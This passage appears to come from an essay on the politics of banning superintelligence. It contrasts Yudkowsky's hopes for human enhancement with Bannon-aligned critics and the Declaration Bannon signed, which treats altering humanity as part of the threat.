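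The new allies do not all accept the four premises either. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that they do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. Someone can want strict rules because of jobs, China or the power of billionaires, and Bannon's remarks in Washington were mostly about China and billionaires. The October statement is closer to the argument about control, because it makes safe and controllable development a condition for lifting the ban.

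Yudkowsky and Bannon both want to stop AI, but they want very different futures. Yudkowsky wants much the same future as Max More, who disagrees with him about stopping AI. If governments banned superintelligence, the difference between Yudkowsky and Bannon would matter at once, because Yudkowsky hopes that people will use the time to make themselves more intelligent, while the Declaration that Bannon signed treats altering humanity as part of the threat.
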